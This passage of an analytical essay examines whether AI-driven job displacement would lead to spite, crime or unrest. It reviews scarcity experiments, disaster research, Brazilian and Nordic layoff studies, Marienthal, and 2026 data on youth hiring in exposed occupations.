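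Who receives the help also matters. In *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues (2026) put 121 young adults through the same speech and arithmetic tasks in front of a jury in white coats that gave no sign of approval. The participants then played the games once with other volunteers and once with members of the jury. On average, they shared 2.8 times out of four with a volunteer and 2.3 times with a juror. They also trusted jurors less and rejected their unfair offers more often. The experiment had no unstressed group, and participants with the strongest physical reactions did not discriminate more, so people may simply dislike sharing with a juror, stressed or not. Still, the result fits ordinary experience. An employee who has just lost her job may be kinder than usual to her colleagues and much less kind to the manager who dismissed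 her.

These studies don't support the idea that pressure by itself makes people selfish or cruel, or the idea that it makes them kinder and more generous. Half an hour of stress in a laboratory is also a poor model of a year without work.

### Lasting scarcity

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, studied people who had lived with scarcity for decades. The 120 participants were livestock herders on communal land in southern Namibia. All were Nama and shared a language and religion. Half lived where the soil yields 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season, and half where it yields less than 100. The fuller working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), attributes the difference to the soil and reports that there had been no migration into or out of the study areas for ten years. It is therefore unlikely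 that spiteful people had simply ended up on the worse land.

The herders played a game that economists call "joy of destruction". Two anonymous players each received 10 Namibian dollars, and each could pay one dollar to destroy five of the other's. Nobody could profit from this, and they played only once, so nobody could take revenge in a later round. In the area with poor pasture, 40% of players paid to do this, compared with 23% in the area with better pasture. Prediger and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they describe this as twice as often. With 60 people in each group, the difference is only just statistically significant. It remained after they controlled for how many animals each person owned, so a herder's own poverty does not explain it.

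Much of the destruction came from fear. The players also had to guess what their partners would do, and about a quarter in each area expected to lose money. Of those, 93% in the poor area destroyed their partner's money, compared with 69% in the better one. Among players who expected no harm, the figures were 22% and 7%. The herders on poor land were therefore no more suspicious than the others, but they were more likely to destroy their partner's money, whether or not they expected to lose their own.

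The same people also played a public-goods game in groups of three. The herders on poor land contributed 47% of their money on average and those on better land about 45%, so scarcity had not made them less cooperative. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can gain something together, and turn spiteful when there is nothing to gain and they fear falling behind. This is a guess, since the experiment did not test motives directly, but it would explain how someone could be generous in one game and destructive in the other.

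*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews similar experiments from around the world. Syrian refugees, for example, destroyed more of each other's money in camp districts with fewer facilities, and were harsher towards people from other districts than towards their own neighbours. The review also includes evidence about fear. In an experiment by Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan, two players built up earnings over several rounds, and a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and make retaliation impossible. The destruction rate was 78% when both players had this option, but nobody used it when only one player had it. In a similar experiment by another team, most players who had chosen to attack preferred a shield once the researchers offered one.

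If that result holds outside the laboratory, protecting people against loss could prevent some of the harm they would otherwise do to each other. Governments can offer this protection through unemployment insurance or a guaranteed income, as long as people trust it to last. People would not trust the basic income that Gawdat forecasts, because he expects the owners of the machines to gradually reduce it.

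Games of this kind probably exaggerate how spiteful people are, because they give players little else to do. Jeon and Mago report that one research team cut destruction sharply by adding a second activity, and almost to zero by describing the money as the group's common property. The Namibian figures therefore don't show that 40% of herders would kill a neighbour's livestock outside the game.

But there is also evidence of real violence. Prediger and colleagues cite Edward Miguel's study of rural Tanzania, where murders of elderly women rose significantly in years of flood or drought. The killers were typically relatives who accused the women of witchcraft, and the victims came from poor households that had lost much of their income. The killers chose victims who were weak and whom their neighbours would let them kill, rather than attacking at random.

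Jeon and Mago describe a milder form of the same danger in eastern Slovakia, where adolescents could destroy money belonging to someone from the Roma minority or from their own ethnic group. Those who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to do the same if the target was Roma. When their peers were peaceful, the discrimination almost disappeared. Scapegoating therefore depends partly on what people see others get away with.

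### Hunger among the Ik

The most famous claim that hunger destroys morality comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who did fieldwork among the Ik, a small people in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he called them loveless, unfriendly and mean, and reported that they abandoned children. He believed scarcity had given them a selfish culture. This culture disgusted him so much that he proposed rounding the Ik up and scattering them across Uganda in groups of about ten, so that it would die out.

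The book reached a large audience. The Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it, and Richard Dawkins used the "utter selfishness" of the Ik as an example of how much human cultures differ.

*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) gives a very different account. Cathryn Townsend worked with the Ik in 2016 and returned in 2017 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, home-brewed beer, clothing and money from day to day. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe that spirits of the earth bring misfortune to people who refuse. They consider it normal to share more in the dry months, which they call the hunger season. One man explained that someone who keeps his whole granary to himself will run out of food anyway, and then nobody will help him.

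Townsend also gave 120 adults 2,000 Ugandan shillings each, about a day's wage, and asked how much they wanted to pass on to an anonymous member of their community. The 30 people who played the plain version of this game gave away 23%. The average in 17 comparable studies elsewhere was 35%, and from these Townsend and colleagues expected any new result to fall between 19% and 52%. The Ik were therefore near the bottom of the normal range. They gave more when the instructions mentioned both a needy recipient and the spirits. The sample was small, and Townsend recruited whoever was in the village at the time, so her daily observations are at least as informative as the game.

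Turnbull was with the Ik during the famine of 1965 and 1966, which killed children and old people he knew. Townsend and colleagues accept that he may have described much of what he saw correctly, but they reject his explanation that the Ik had adopted a culture of selfishness. They think the Ik had become too exhausted to cooperate, and that they shared again once they had something to share. The linguist Bernd Heine had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. When he did fieldwork among the Ik in 1983, two years after another famine and a cholera epidemic, he sometimes felt he was dealing with a different people from the one in Turnbull's book. Heine also found serious faults in Turnbull's methods, so part of Turnbull's account may never have been true.

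Extreme hunger can evidently stop people from helping each other, at least for a time. Scarcity that falls short of starvation seems to let cooperation continue but make some people more spiteful towards rivals. If workers lose their jobs to AI in a country with any kind of welfare system, their circumstances will be much closer to those of the Namibian herders than to those of the Ik in 1966.

### What people do in disasters

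In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, experts race to stop an epidemic in New Orleans while keeping the press quiet, because they think the public would panic if it knew. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that disaster films have repeated this plot ever since. Around 1950, sociologists began to interview survivors of real disasters, and they found little panic.

Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963, defined panic narrowly, as flight by people who have lost control of themselves and stopped considering others. He thought it happened only when people believed they might soon be trapped, felt powerless, and felt that nobody would help them. A fire in a crowded nightclub with one exit can produce all three conditions, but few other disasters do. People usually leave a dangerous place with their families or colleagues, and some go back for those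 who are missing. After earthquakes, neighbours often dig out many of the survivors before professional rescuers arrive.

Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes also found that looting was rare after natural disasters, though rumours of it were common. The few looters tended to act alone and in secret, and other residents condemned them. In riots, by contrast, people looted openly and often with their neighbours' approval.

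In an interview excerpted in *Elite Panic* on Schneier on Security, the writer Rebecca Solnit says that decades of cautious research left disaster sociologists with great confidence in human nature and a deep distrust of institutions.

The London bombings of 7 July 2005 are a good test because the danger came from other people. Four suicide bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus, killing 52 people. Many passengers waited in dark, smoke-filled tunnels without knowing whether a fire or another explosion would follow. Drury, Cocking and Reicher, in *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. They found that selfish behaviour was rare and mutual help was more common. The danger itself gave at least some survivors a sense of unity with the strangers around them, which was linked to helping.

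In *20 years since the London bombings* (2025), John Drury recalls being in a crowd of grumbling commuters whom staff ordered off their trains on the morning of the bombings. People in such a crowd normally have nothing in common except a wish to get to work. Drury and his colleagues defend the theory that a shared threat turns them into a group, and that they then treat each other as fellow members.

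Survivors' accounts may leave out their own selfish behaviour, since someone who pushed past an injured passenger is unlikely to admit it. But witnesses had less reason to hide what others did, and a stampede would have been hard to overlook.

### Hurricane Katrina

Seven weeks after the London bombings, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees that protected New Orleans and flooded about four-fifths of the city. Tens of thousands of people took shelter in the Superdome stadium and the convention centre, without enough food, water or working toilets. Mayor Ray Nagin said on television that armed gangs were killing and raping people in the Superdome. The police chief, Eddie Compass, said that babies were being raped. News organisations repeated such stories around the world, and there was a rumour that 200 bodies were in the stadium.

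About four weeks after the storm, reporters from the city's newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, checked these claims with the people who had collected the dead. Workers had removed six bodies from the Superdome. Four of the people had died of natural causes, one of an overdose and one apparently by suicide. Of the four bodies at the convention centre, only one appeared to be that of a murder victim. Compass later acknowledged that the police had no official report of a murder or a rape in the shelters. There had been no massacre, though some assaults probably went unrecorded because victims would have had trouble finding anyone to report them to.

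People did loot after Hurricane Katrina, which makes it an exception to the rule that disasters produce almost no looting. Many took food, water and medicine they needed, but others took televisions, and some police officers joined in. Volunteers also brought their own boats and rescued people from roofs, and residents looked after elderly strangers in the shelters.

The official response did serious harm. Two days after the storm, with people still stranded in their homes, Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop rescuing them and deal with looters. Governor Kathleen Blanco announced that troops with loaded rifles had arrived, that they knew how to shoot and kill, and that she expected them to do so if necessary. Police from the neighbouring town of Gretna blocked a bridge and turned back people trying to walk out of the flooded city. On 4 September, New Orleans police officers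 opened fire on unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge. They wounded four and killed two, which is more than are known to have been murdered in the two shelters. The police then invented a story to cover up the shooting, and five former officers pleaded guilty in 2016.

### Elite panic

The official response in New Orleans was a clear case of elite panic, in which officials do harm because they fear a violent public. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess introduced the term. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) distinguishes three possibilities: those in charge may fear that the public will panic, cause a panic, or panic themselves. The symptoms listed by the sociologist Kathleen Tierney, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Elite panic*, include fear of the poor and of minorities, an obsession with looting, readiness to use deadly force, and acting on rumour, all of which were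 present in New Orleans.

In *7/7 and the promise of community resilience*, Drury and Cocking write that people formed close communities after both Hurricane Katrina and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, and that the authorities often saw these communities as a threat and sometimes suppressed them by force.

The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* offers a plausible explanation of why officials wrongly expect the public to panic. Leaders know that the public will judge them by how they handle a crisis, but they can't control events or even find out what is happening. Meanwhile, ordinary people are organising themselves without asking permission. A leader in that position, even one who isn't cruel, feels helpless, distrusts the public and holds back information. In early 2020, for example, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, told residents to go about their lives as the coronavirus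 spread, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

Clarke and Chess rightly call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Their well-chosen examples show that elite panic happens, but not how often. Disasters in which officials stay calm are less likely to be written about. Officials who send police to protect shops are also sometimes right to do so.

### Blackouts and a pandemic

More police would have helped in New York on the night of 13 July 1977, when lightning cut off the city's electricity for about a day. People looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops and lit more than 1,000 fires, and the police arrested nearly 3,800 people. The power had also failed across the city in November 1965, but that night passed almost peacefully.

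The 1965 blackout began in the early evening, when many shopkeepers were still in their shops. The 1977 blackout began after nine on a hot night, when the shops were shut. By then the city had come close to bankruptcy and had laid off thousands of its employees, including police officers. Unemployment was high in the neighbourhoods where most of the looting took place. It is impossible to say exactly how much each of these differences mattered. But darkness alone clearly does not turn New Yorkers into looters, and years of economic decline may have made many people ready to loot when they had the chance.

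Quarantelli himself studied another exception, the Caribbean island of St Croix, where people looted on a large scale after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. He pointed to great inequality, petty crime that people already tolerated, and a police force that had stopped working. In both places, the disaster exposed an existing division. This weakens the cooperation argument, because a transition that made societies more unequal would create the conditions in which solidarity after disasters has failed before.

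In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, British shoppers emptied the shelves of pasta and toilet paper. That same month, the government asked for 250,000 volunteers to help people who had to stay at home, and about 750,000 signed up within days. The market research company Kantar found that only about 3% of people who bought dried pasta took extraordinary amounts. Most people shopped a little more often and bought slightly more, which was reasonable for each household but added up to more than the shops could supply.

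The pandemic lasted much longer than a hurricane, and there are signs that it wore people down. Jeon and Mago describe a study that surveyed Chinese university students before and after the outbreak. Those more exposed to the virus became more willing to harm others in experiments, though no less willing to help. In Japan, where the government had asked businesses to close, people gave up their own money to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open. Their anger eased and they stopped doing this when they learned that a shop was following safety rules or was close to bankruptcy.

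### How far displacement resembles a disaster

Displacement by AI would differ from a disaster in three ways that complicate the use of disaster research to support the cooperation argument. A disaster is sudden, strikes many people at once and usually makes nobody rich, whereas displacement by AI would be slow and uneven, and some people would profit from it.

The difference in speed matters because solidarity seems to arise when people can see that they are all in the same danger at the same moment, as the passengers in the London tunnels could. If a company replaces its translators this spring and its accountants next winter, each person gets the news alone, and may feel ashamed rather than angry. Some of those who still have jobs will conclude that they are safe, or that the people who lost theirs were not very good at their work. Disasters also end, and people can make an extraordinary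 effort for two weeks that they could not keep up for ten years.

Unevenness matters even more, because people react strongly to unfair procedures. Jeon and Mago report an experiment by Kerstin Grosch and Holger Rau in which people did the same kind of work but only some were paid. In one version, the experimenters discriminated against certain workers regardless of how well they had done. In others, they paid according to performance or chose arbitrarily. The unpaid workers could then destroy the paid workers' earnings. They destroyed significantly more after discrimination than in the other versions, even though the paid workers had not made the decision. Almost all of them did so, including those who did not otherwise mind inequality much.

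The unpaid workers lost just as much whether or not the choice was arbitrary, so they evidently objected more to how somebody had decided that they should lose than to the loss itself. In another experiment in the review, people with low incomes destroyed less when they had a chance to move up, particularly if effort rather than luck decided who did. Employers and governments may therefore be able to reduce hostility, even without saving any jobs, by choosing openly who loses their job and giving those people a realistic way back. But Amodei fears that they will have no way back if AI takes over the neighbouring occupations at the same time.

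As for winners, the closest comparison may be an accident caused by a company. In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska and ruined many people who fished for a living. Exxon paid some locals well to help with the clean-up, and their neighbours called them "spillionaires". The court case over damages lasted until 2008. The sociologist William Freudenburg used the phrase "corrosive community" for places like these, where people argue for years about who was to blame, who was really hurt and who made money. He contrasted them with the helpful communities that tend to form after natural disasters. AI displacement resembles the oil spill in all these respects, and the companies responsible are easy to identify.

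People who gain from a transition to AI may behave badly too. Jeon and Mago describe experiments in which people first competed and then could destroy each other's money. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did. It therefore makes sense to watch for spite among those who gain as well as among the unemployed.

Despite these differences, some of this evidence applies to a transition to AI, though less than optimists would like. The Namibian herders and the Ik are better evidence than the London passengers because their hardship lasted for years. They suggest that people can keep cooperating through long periods of scarcity, especially when any of them may need help next. Solidarity should also survive among people who can see that they share a loss, such as workers who all lose their jobs on the day a plant closes, or residents of a town that depended on it. It is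 much less likely to extend to the engineers and shareholders who gained from the closure. Disaster research also cannot rule out a rise in theft or violence after layoffs. Only the records of people who lost their jobs can settle that question.

The findings about fear carry over best, because they don't depend on the hardship being sudden or shared. Players attacked when they expected an attack, and officials in New Orleans treated stranded residents as a threat while repeating stories of killings and rapes that proved largely unfounded. A government that expects the unemployed to riot could make the same mistake, for instance by surveilling critics of AI or paying for police instead of support. The officials in New Orleans did harm within days, before anyone had checked the rumours. A slow transition would leave time to check such rumours, but a government that didn't want to check them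 could keep acting on them for years.

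## What losing a job does to people's conduct

It is hard to tell whether losing a job leads people to behave badly, because employers don't choose at random whom to dismiss. Someone who steals from the till or fights with colleagues is more likely than others both to lose their job and to end up in court. Simply comparing employed and unemployed people would therefore exaggerate the effect of unemployment. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) avoids this problem by studying mass layoffs.

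### Mass layoffs in Brazil

When a firm dismisses a third of its staff because it lost its biggest customer, the dismissals have little to do with how any one worker behaves. Britto and colleagues looked at firms with at least 15 workers that dismissed at least 33% of them within a year. They linked Brazil's register of formal jobs to criminal cases that courts opened between 2009 and 2017. The court files identify defendants only by name, so the study covers only men whose full name is unique in the country. About half of Brazilian adults have such a name, because most Brazilians have several surnames.

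The researchers paired each man who lost his job between 2012 and 2014 with one who kept his that year. The two were the same age, had similar wages and the same length of service, and worked in the same state and industry. The effect of job loss is then a difference between two differences:

effect = (displaced men's rate after − before) − (matched men's rate after − before).

Subtracting the change among the matched men removes the effects of influences shared by both groups, such as a recession or a police crackdown. The gap between the groups was steady before the layoffs, so the displaced men were not already getting into more and more trouble.

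Of the men who lost their jobs, 0.52% faced a new prosecution in the year before the layoff. Over the next four years, job loss raised the yearly rate by 0.12 percentage points, or 23%, and the effect did not fade. Prosecutions for crimes that bring in money, such as theft and drug dealing, rose by 43%, and those for violent crimes by 17%. Robbery rose by 91% and homicide by 32%.

Police may watch unemployed men more closely, which would raise prosecutions even if crime stayed the same. To check this, Britto and colleagues counted only men the police caught in the act, since officials have less discretion in such cases. These prosecutions are a small part of the total, but they rose by 134%, even more than prosecutions overall.

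Prosecutions also rose by 18% among adult sons who lived with a laid-off parent, although the sons' own employment did not change. This estimate is only just statistically significant, and it comes mainly from poorer households, because the welfare register that records who lives together covers few others. Prosecutions did not change significantly among brothers of laid-off workers or male partners of laid-off women.

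Britto and colleagues then used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to estimate how the effect of job loss on crime varied among men. The predicted rise in crime was 7% for the tenth of men with the smallest effect and 68% for the tenth with the largest. Age and time in the job mattered most. The half of the men with larger predicted effects averaged 29 years old and 13 months in the job, compared with 33 years and 24 months for the other half. The same analysis predicts a significant rise for 98% of the men, so the abstract's description of the effect as "entirely driven" by young workers and those with short service is too strong.

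Education made no difference in this analysis. If that is right, the results may also apply to office workers, whose jobs AI threatens first. But Britto and colleagues had reported in a 2020 draft that the effect was considerably stronger among less-educated men, so the finding about education is less secure than the one about age.

### What unemployment benefits did

Young men who are new to a job have few savings and get little severance pay. If they lose the job, they may turn to crime because they run out of money, in which case unemployment benefits should make crime less likely. But men who receive benefits differ in many ways from men who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading.

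Britto and colleagues used a rule in Brazil's unemployment benefit system. A worker who has claimed benefits after one dismissal can claim again only if at least 16 months pass before the next. A man who claimed after being dismissed on 1 January 2010 could claim again if he was dismissed in early May 2011, but not in mid-April. Men just short of 16 months and men just past it are otherwise much alike, so which of them can claim is almost random.

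Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. Here they plot the prosecution rate against the time between dismissals, fit a line on each side of the cut-off, and measure the jump between the two lines at the cut-off. If the only pattern is that men with longer gaps between dismissals tend to commit fewer crimes, both lines will slope but there will be no jump.

The method fails if people can put themselves on the favourable side of the cut-off, for example by persuading an employer to delay a dismissal by a week. Firms in Brazil also make many of their dismissals around the turn of the month, which can create uneven numbers at the cut-off. Britto and colleagues therefore left out men whose earlier dismissal fell near the turn of a month. Among the rest, they found no bunching just past 16 months, and men on either side of the cut-off had similar prosecution rates before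 losing their jobs.

That left 270,880 men within 60 days of the cut-off. Qualifying raised the share who drew benefits from 7% to 64%, and benefits replaced almost 80% of their previous pay. In the six months after the layoff, courts opened cases against 0.37% of the men who just failed to qualify. The rate was 0.077 percentage points, or 21%, lower among those who just qualified. Qualifying led only 57 in every 100 men to draw benefits, so the fall among those men was about 0.077 / 0.57 = 0.135 points, or 37%. That fall is larger than the average rise in crime after job loss, so Britto and colleagues conclude that benefits cancelled the rise.

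The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because if benefits had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in 12. The fall was clearer among men under 30, at 30%, while older men showed no significant change.

Unemployment benefits in Brazil last three to five months, and their effect on crime ended when the payments stopped. Police caught men who had used up all five months committing crimes at a 36% higher rate as soon as the payments ended. The men had known the date of the last payment for months, but many evidently could not save enough or find work in time.

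These results also count against the idea that people commit crimes because they have nothing to do. Men who qualified for benefits worked 39% fewer months in the first half-year than men who did not, so they had more free time, yet they committed fewer crimes. Lack of money explains this better, but it doesn't explain why job loss also led to more traffic offences and a 44% rise in prosecutions for disobeying officials, since neither offence brings in money. Britto and colleagues attribute these increases to psychological stress, which their data could not measure directly.

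### One million displaced workers

Suppose a million men like those in the study lose their jobs. If they had kept their jobs, 5,200 of them (0.52%) would have faced a new prosecution within a year. Job loss adds another 1,200 (0.12%). If benefits cancel the increase for six months and have no effect afterwards, they prevent half of the first year's extra cases.

| Men facing a new prosecution, per million | No job loss | Job loss | Job loss, with benefits for the first six months |
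|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5,200 | 6,400 | 5,800 |
| Four years, added up | 20,800 | 25,600 | 25,000 |

The four-year figures count a man once for each year in which he faces a new case. The benefits column probably understates how much benefits reduce crime, because the 23% rise is an average that includes many men who received them. A million men with no benefits would probably commit more crimes than the middle column shows.

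The calculation also leaves out a lot of crime. The defendant's name is missing from almost half of the court records, and correcting for this would nearly double the figures, to about 2,350 extra men a year. It is harder to correct for crimes that victims did not report or police did not solve. The study covers only men. It excludes sexual offences and domestic violence because judges often keep those cases secret, and it counts a murder and a traffic offence equally. If 100,000 of the displaced workers had an adult son at home, the 18% rise among sons would add roughly 190 defendants a year.

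Even with the correction for missing names, nearly 99% of the displaced men would face no new prosecution in a given year. Premise 1 of the bad-behaviour argument therefore holds only weakly for individuals. Job loss causes crime, but only among a small minority, and this evidence comes from a country with one of the highest homicide rates in the world (30.7 per 100,000 people in 2017). A pessimist can fairly reply that a small minority is enough to make a town frightening to live in, particularly if robberies nearly double.

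### Richer countries and violence at home

Norway's generous welfare state did not prevent the increase altogether. Mari Rege and colleagues (2019) followed young men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1992 and 2008, and found that criminal charges against them rose by about 20% in the following year. The percentage is close to the Brazilian one, but Norway has much less crime to begin with, so the same rise means far fewer victims. The increase was larger on weekdays than at weekends, which suggests that idle time played some part in Norway.

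Patrick Bennett and Amine Ouazad studied Danish workers who lost their jobs in the early 1990s after years at the same firm, and also found that crime rose. But Britto and colleagues report that the Danish study found no effect of benefits on crime when the state paid them without requiring training or a job search. Brazilian benefits had no such requirements and did reduce crime. The difference may be due to who lost their jobs. The long-serving Danish workers probably had savings, and benefits also had little effect on crime among the older men in Brazil.

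*Job Displacement, Unemployment Benefits and Domestic Violence*, by Sonia Bhalotra, Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, used Brazilian court, shelter and health records and found that domestic violence rose substantially when a man lost his job, and also when a woman lost hers. Unemployment benefits for men did not reduce the violence while they were being paid, and the risk was higher after they ended. The researchers' explanation is that job loss left couples with less money and more time together, and that benefits replaced some of the money but also kept men at home for longer.

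In Britain, by contrast, Dan Anderberg and colleagues (2016) compared local unemployment rates with survey reports of abuse and found that partner violence fell where male unemployment rose but increased where female unemployment rose. They argue that a man who may soon depend on his partner's income has a reason to control himself, while a woman without an income finds it harder to leave. Both studies could be right, since local unemployment mostly measures people's fear of losing a job, whereas the Brazilian records cover people who lost one. In both studies, women were in more danger when women lost work. This is worrying because AI can do much of the work of secretaries and other clerical staff, most of whom are women.

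### Withdrawal in Marienthal

Most people who lose their jobs commit no crime, so court records are little help in learning how people usually react. The best-known account of their reactions comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, where the textile factory that employed most of them closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel began to study the village in late 1931, when about three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment relief, and published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal") in 1933.

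The researchers found that people did less of almost everything, and they saw very little of the revolt that many at the time expected from mass unemployment. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and its readers had far more time. When the researchers watched people walk down the main street, about two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, while most of the women, who still had households to run, kept going. When the men filled in time sheets, they could hardly say how they had spent the day. The largest group of families, which the researchers called "resigned", looked after their children and homes but had no plans and expected nothing.

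Some people in Marienthal did behave badly. They stole coal, and when a cat or dog disappeared, its owner assumed that somebody had eaten it and did not bother to report it. More people than before wrote to the authorities to accuse neighbours of earning money while on relief, and many of these accusations were false. The accusers resembled the Namibian herders who paid to destroy each other's money, and nobody in Marienthal gained much from the accusations either.

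It is hard to tell how much of the apathy came from the loss of work and how much from poverty, because Jahoda and her colleagues had no similar village with a working factory to compare with Marienthal. The families who kept their spirits up had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, and the most apathetic had 19. The relief rules also discouraged activity, since a man could lose his payments for taking a small job or playing the harmonica for money.

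Withdrawal makes it less likely that large numbers of people will cause harm, because someone who can barely fill a day is unlikely to attack anybody. But it also weakens the cooperation argument. The unemployed can restrain those who gain power from AI only if some of them organise, and Marienthal's clubs and political groups lost members after the factory closed, just when people had the most time for them.

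### Whether money can replace a job

Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a daily structure, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose and a status, and keeps them active. If she was right, a basic income would solve only part of the problem.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of work from the effect of income in a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They gave some people paid work and others the same money without work. The workers' psychological well-being improved much more than that of the people who received only cash, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees in camps have few other ways to fill the day, so people elsewhere may need a job less than they do.

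Pensioners have no job, but most of them are neither apathetic nor criminal. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although little else about their days had changed. Nobody expected them to work any more. This suggests that much of the damage from unemployment comes from losing status rather than from lacking work. The damage might therefore shrink if AI took so many jobs that nobody expected people to have one. It would be worst in the years before that, when most people still work.

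Regular payments seem to reduce some kinds of crime. Britto and colleagues cite a study of Alaska, which pays every resident a yearly share of its oil revenue. The payments reduced property crime, but incidents involving drugs or alcohol increased. A basic income would probably prevent many thefts, but there is little reason to expect it to restore the standing or sense of purpose that people lose with their jobs.

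### How much displacement AI has caused by late 2026

Premise 2 requires AI to displace people on a large scale. By late 2026 it had not visibly done so in any country with good data. Researchers disagree about whether AI has begun to shut young people out of certain occupations.

The strongest evidence that AI has displaced workers comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records of millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The figure is relative, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs to AI. The gap may also have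 causes other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first results were published in 2025.

A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, published in October 2026, supports this. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 8% in the least exposed, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap narrows with age, from 20.8 percentage points among people aged 21 to 29 to 3.8 among people over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*.

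However, the number of young people leaving permanent jobs in exposed occupations also fell, by 23%. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer places to fill, so the number of young people in work has fallen much less than the number of hires. Firms that use AI intensively showed no significant fall in total employment compared with others. The researchers did not measure firms' AI use until early 2026, long after the hiring gap had appeared, and they do not claim that AI caused the gap.

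A Statistics Canada study from the same month, described in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, found a different pattern. It compares hiring rates in the six months before November 2022 with those in the six months before August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists, adds that the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

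European studies conflict in the same way. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found full-time employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14% since 2022. Eurofound, a European Union agency, found that across all 27 member states hiring had slowed about as much for people aged 30 to 49 as for the young.

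The results differ partly because the American study counts people in work, the French one counts hires, and each sorts occupations by exposure in its own way. These differences cannot explain why the Canadian figures run in the opposite direction. AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level office jobs, at least in the United States, but nobody can yet separate its effect from those of interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom. Amodei forecast that AI could displace half of such jobs within five years. The decline to date is nowhere near that, but the forecast has several years left to run. Firms' use of AI also remains modest, as DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) points out, so employment figures up to now are weak evidence of what will happen if firms use it fully.

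If displacement does grow in this way, many of those affected will be young people who never get a first job, rather than workers who lose one. No study of layoffs covers them. They lose no wage and no colleagues, so the shock may be milder. But in Brazil, job loss led to the most crime among people their age, and most of them have few savings. They also wouldn't qualify for the benefits that helped there, which require six months of continuous employment. A government that wanted to protect them would have to pay people who have never worked, or help them find a first job.

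## When economic loss turns into unrest, and when it does not

Premise 3 of the bad-behaviour argument is that bad conduct will add up to serious harm because societies will fail to absorb it. A few more thefts by laid-off workers would make a town less safe without threatening a government. The danger is more worrying if the people who lose from AI act together. They could riot, wreck machines, turn on a minority or elect politicians who will punish that minority. Economic losses have at times led to each of these, but large losses have also passed with hardly any unrest.

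### Three accounts of rebellion

The term "relative deprivation" comes from Samuel Stouffer's research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Military policemen were more satisfied with their chances of promotion than airmen were, although the air corps promoted people much faster. An airman who had not been promoted could see many others who had, while a military policeman had few such people to envy.

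In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr turned this idea into a theory of political violence. He defined relative deprivation as the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. The gap can open when prospects get worse while expectations stay the same, when expectations rise but prospects do not, or when both rise for years and then prospects suddenly fall. The gap makes people angry. Their anger becomes political if they blame the government or think it could help them, and violent if they also think violence is justified and might work. Gurr expected the worst violence where rebels and the state were about equally strong.

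On this account, a graduate who borrowed money to train for an office job and cannot find one is deprived even if her parents never had such a job. A basic income would not close the gap between what she expected and what she has unless she also came to expect less. Rapid economic growth might even widen the gap by raising everyone's idea of a normal life.

In *The Politics of Social Status* (2017), Noam Gidron and Peter Hall focus instead on status. They used surveys from 20 rich democracies in which people placed themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top. People who placed themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of the countries, the self-rated status of men without a university degree had fallen relative to other people's since 1987. Gidron and Hall suggest that these men lost secure jobs that had earned them respect, while society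 came to value education and cultural openness more, and that parties promising to restore the old order therefore appeal to them. The evidence is a correlation, and people may rate their status lower because they already dislike how society is changing. But if this account is right, compensation alone will not calm people, and they may resent employers less than they resent groups whose status seems to be rising.

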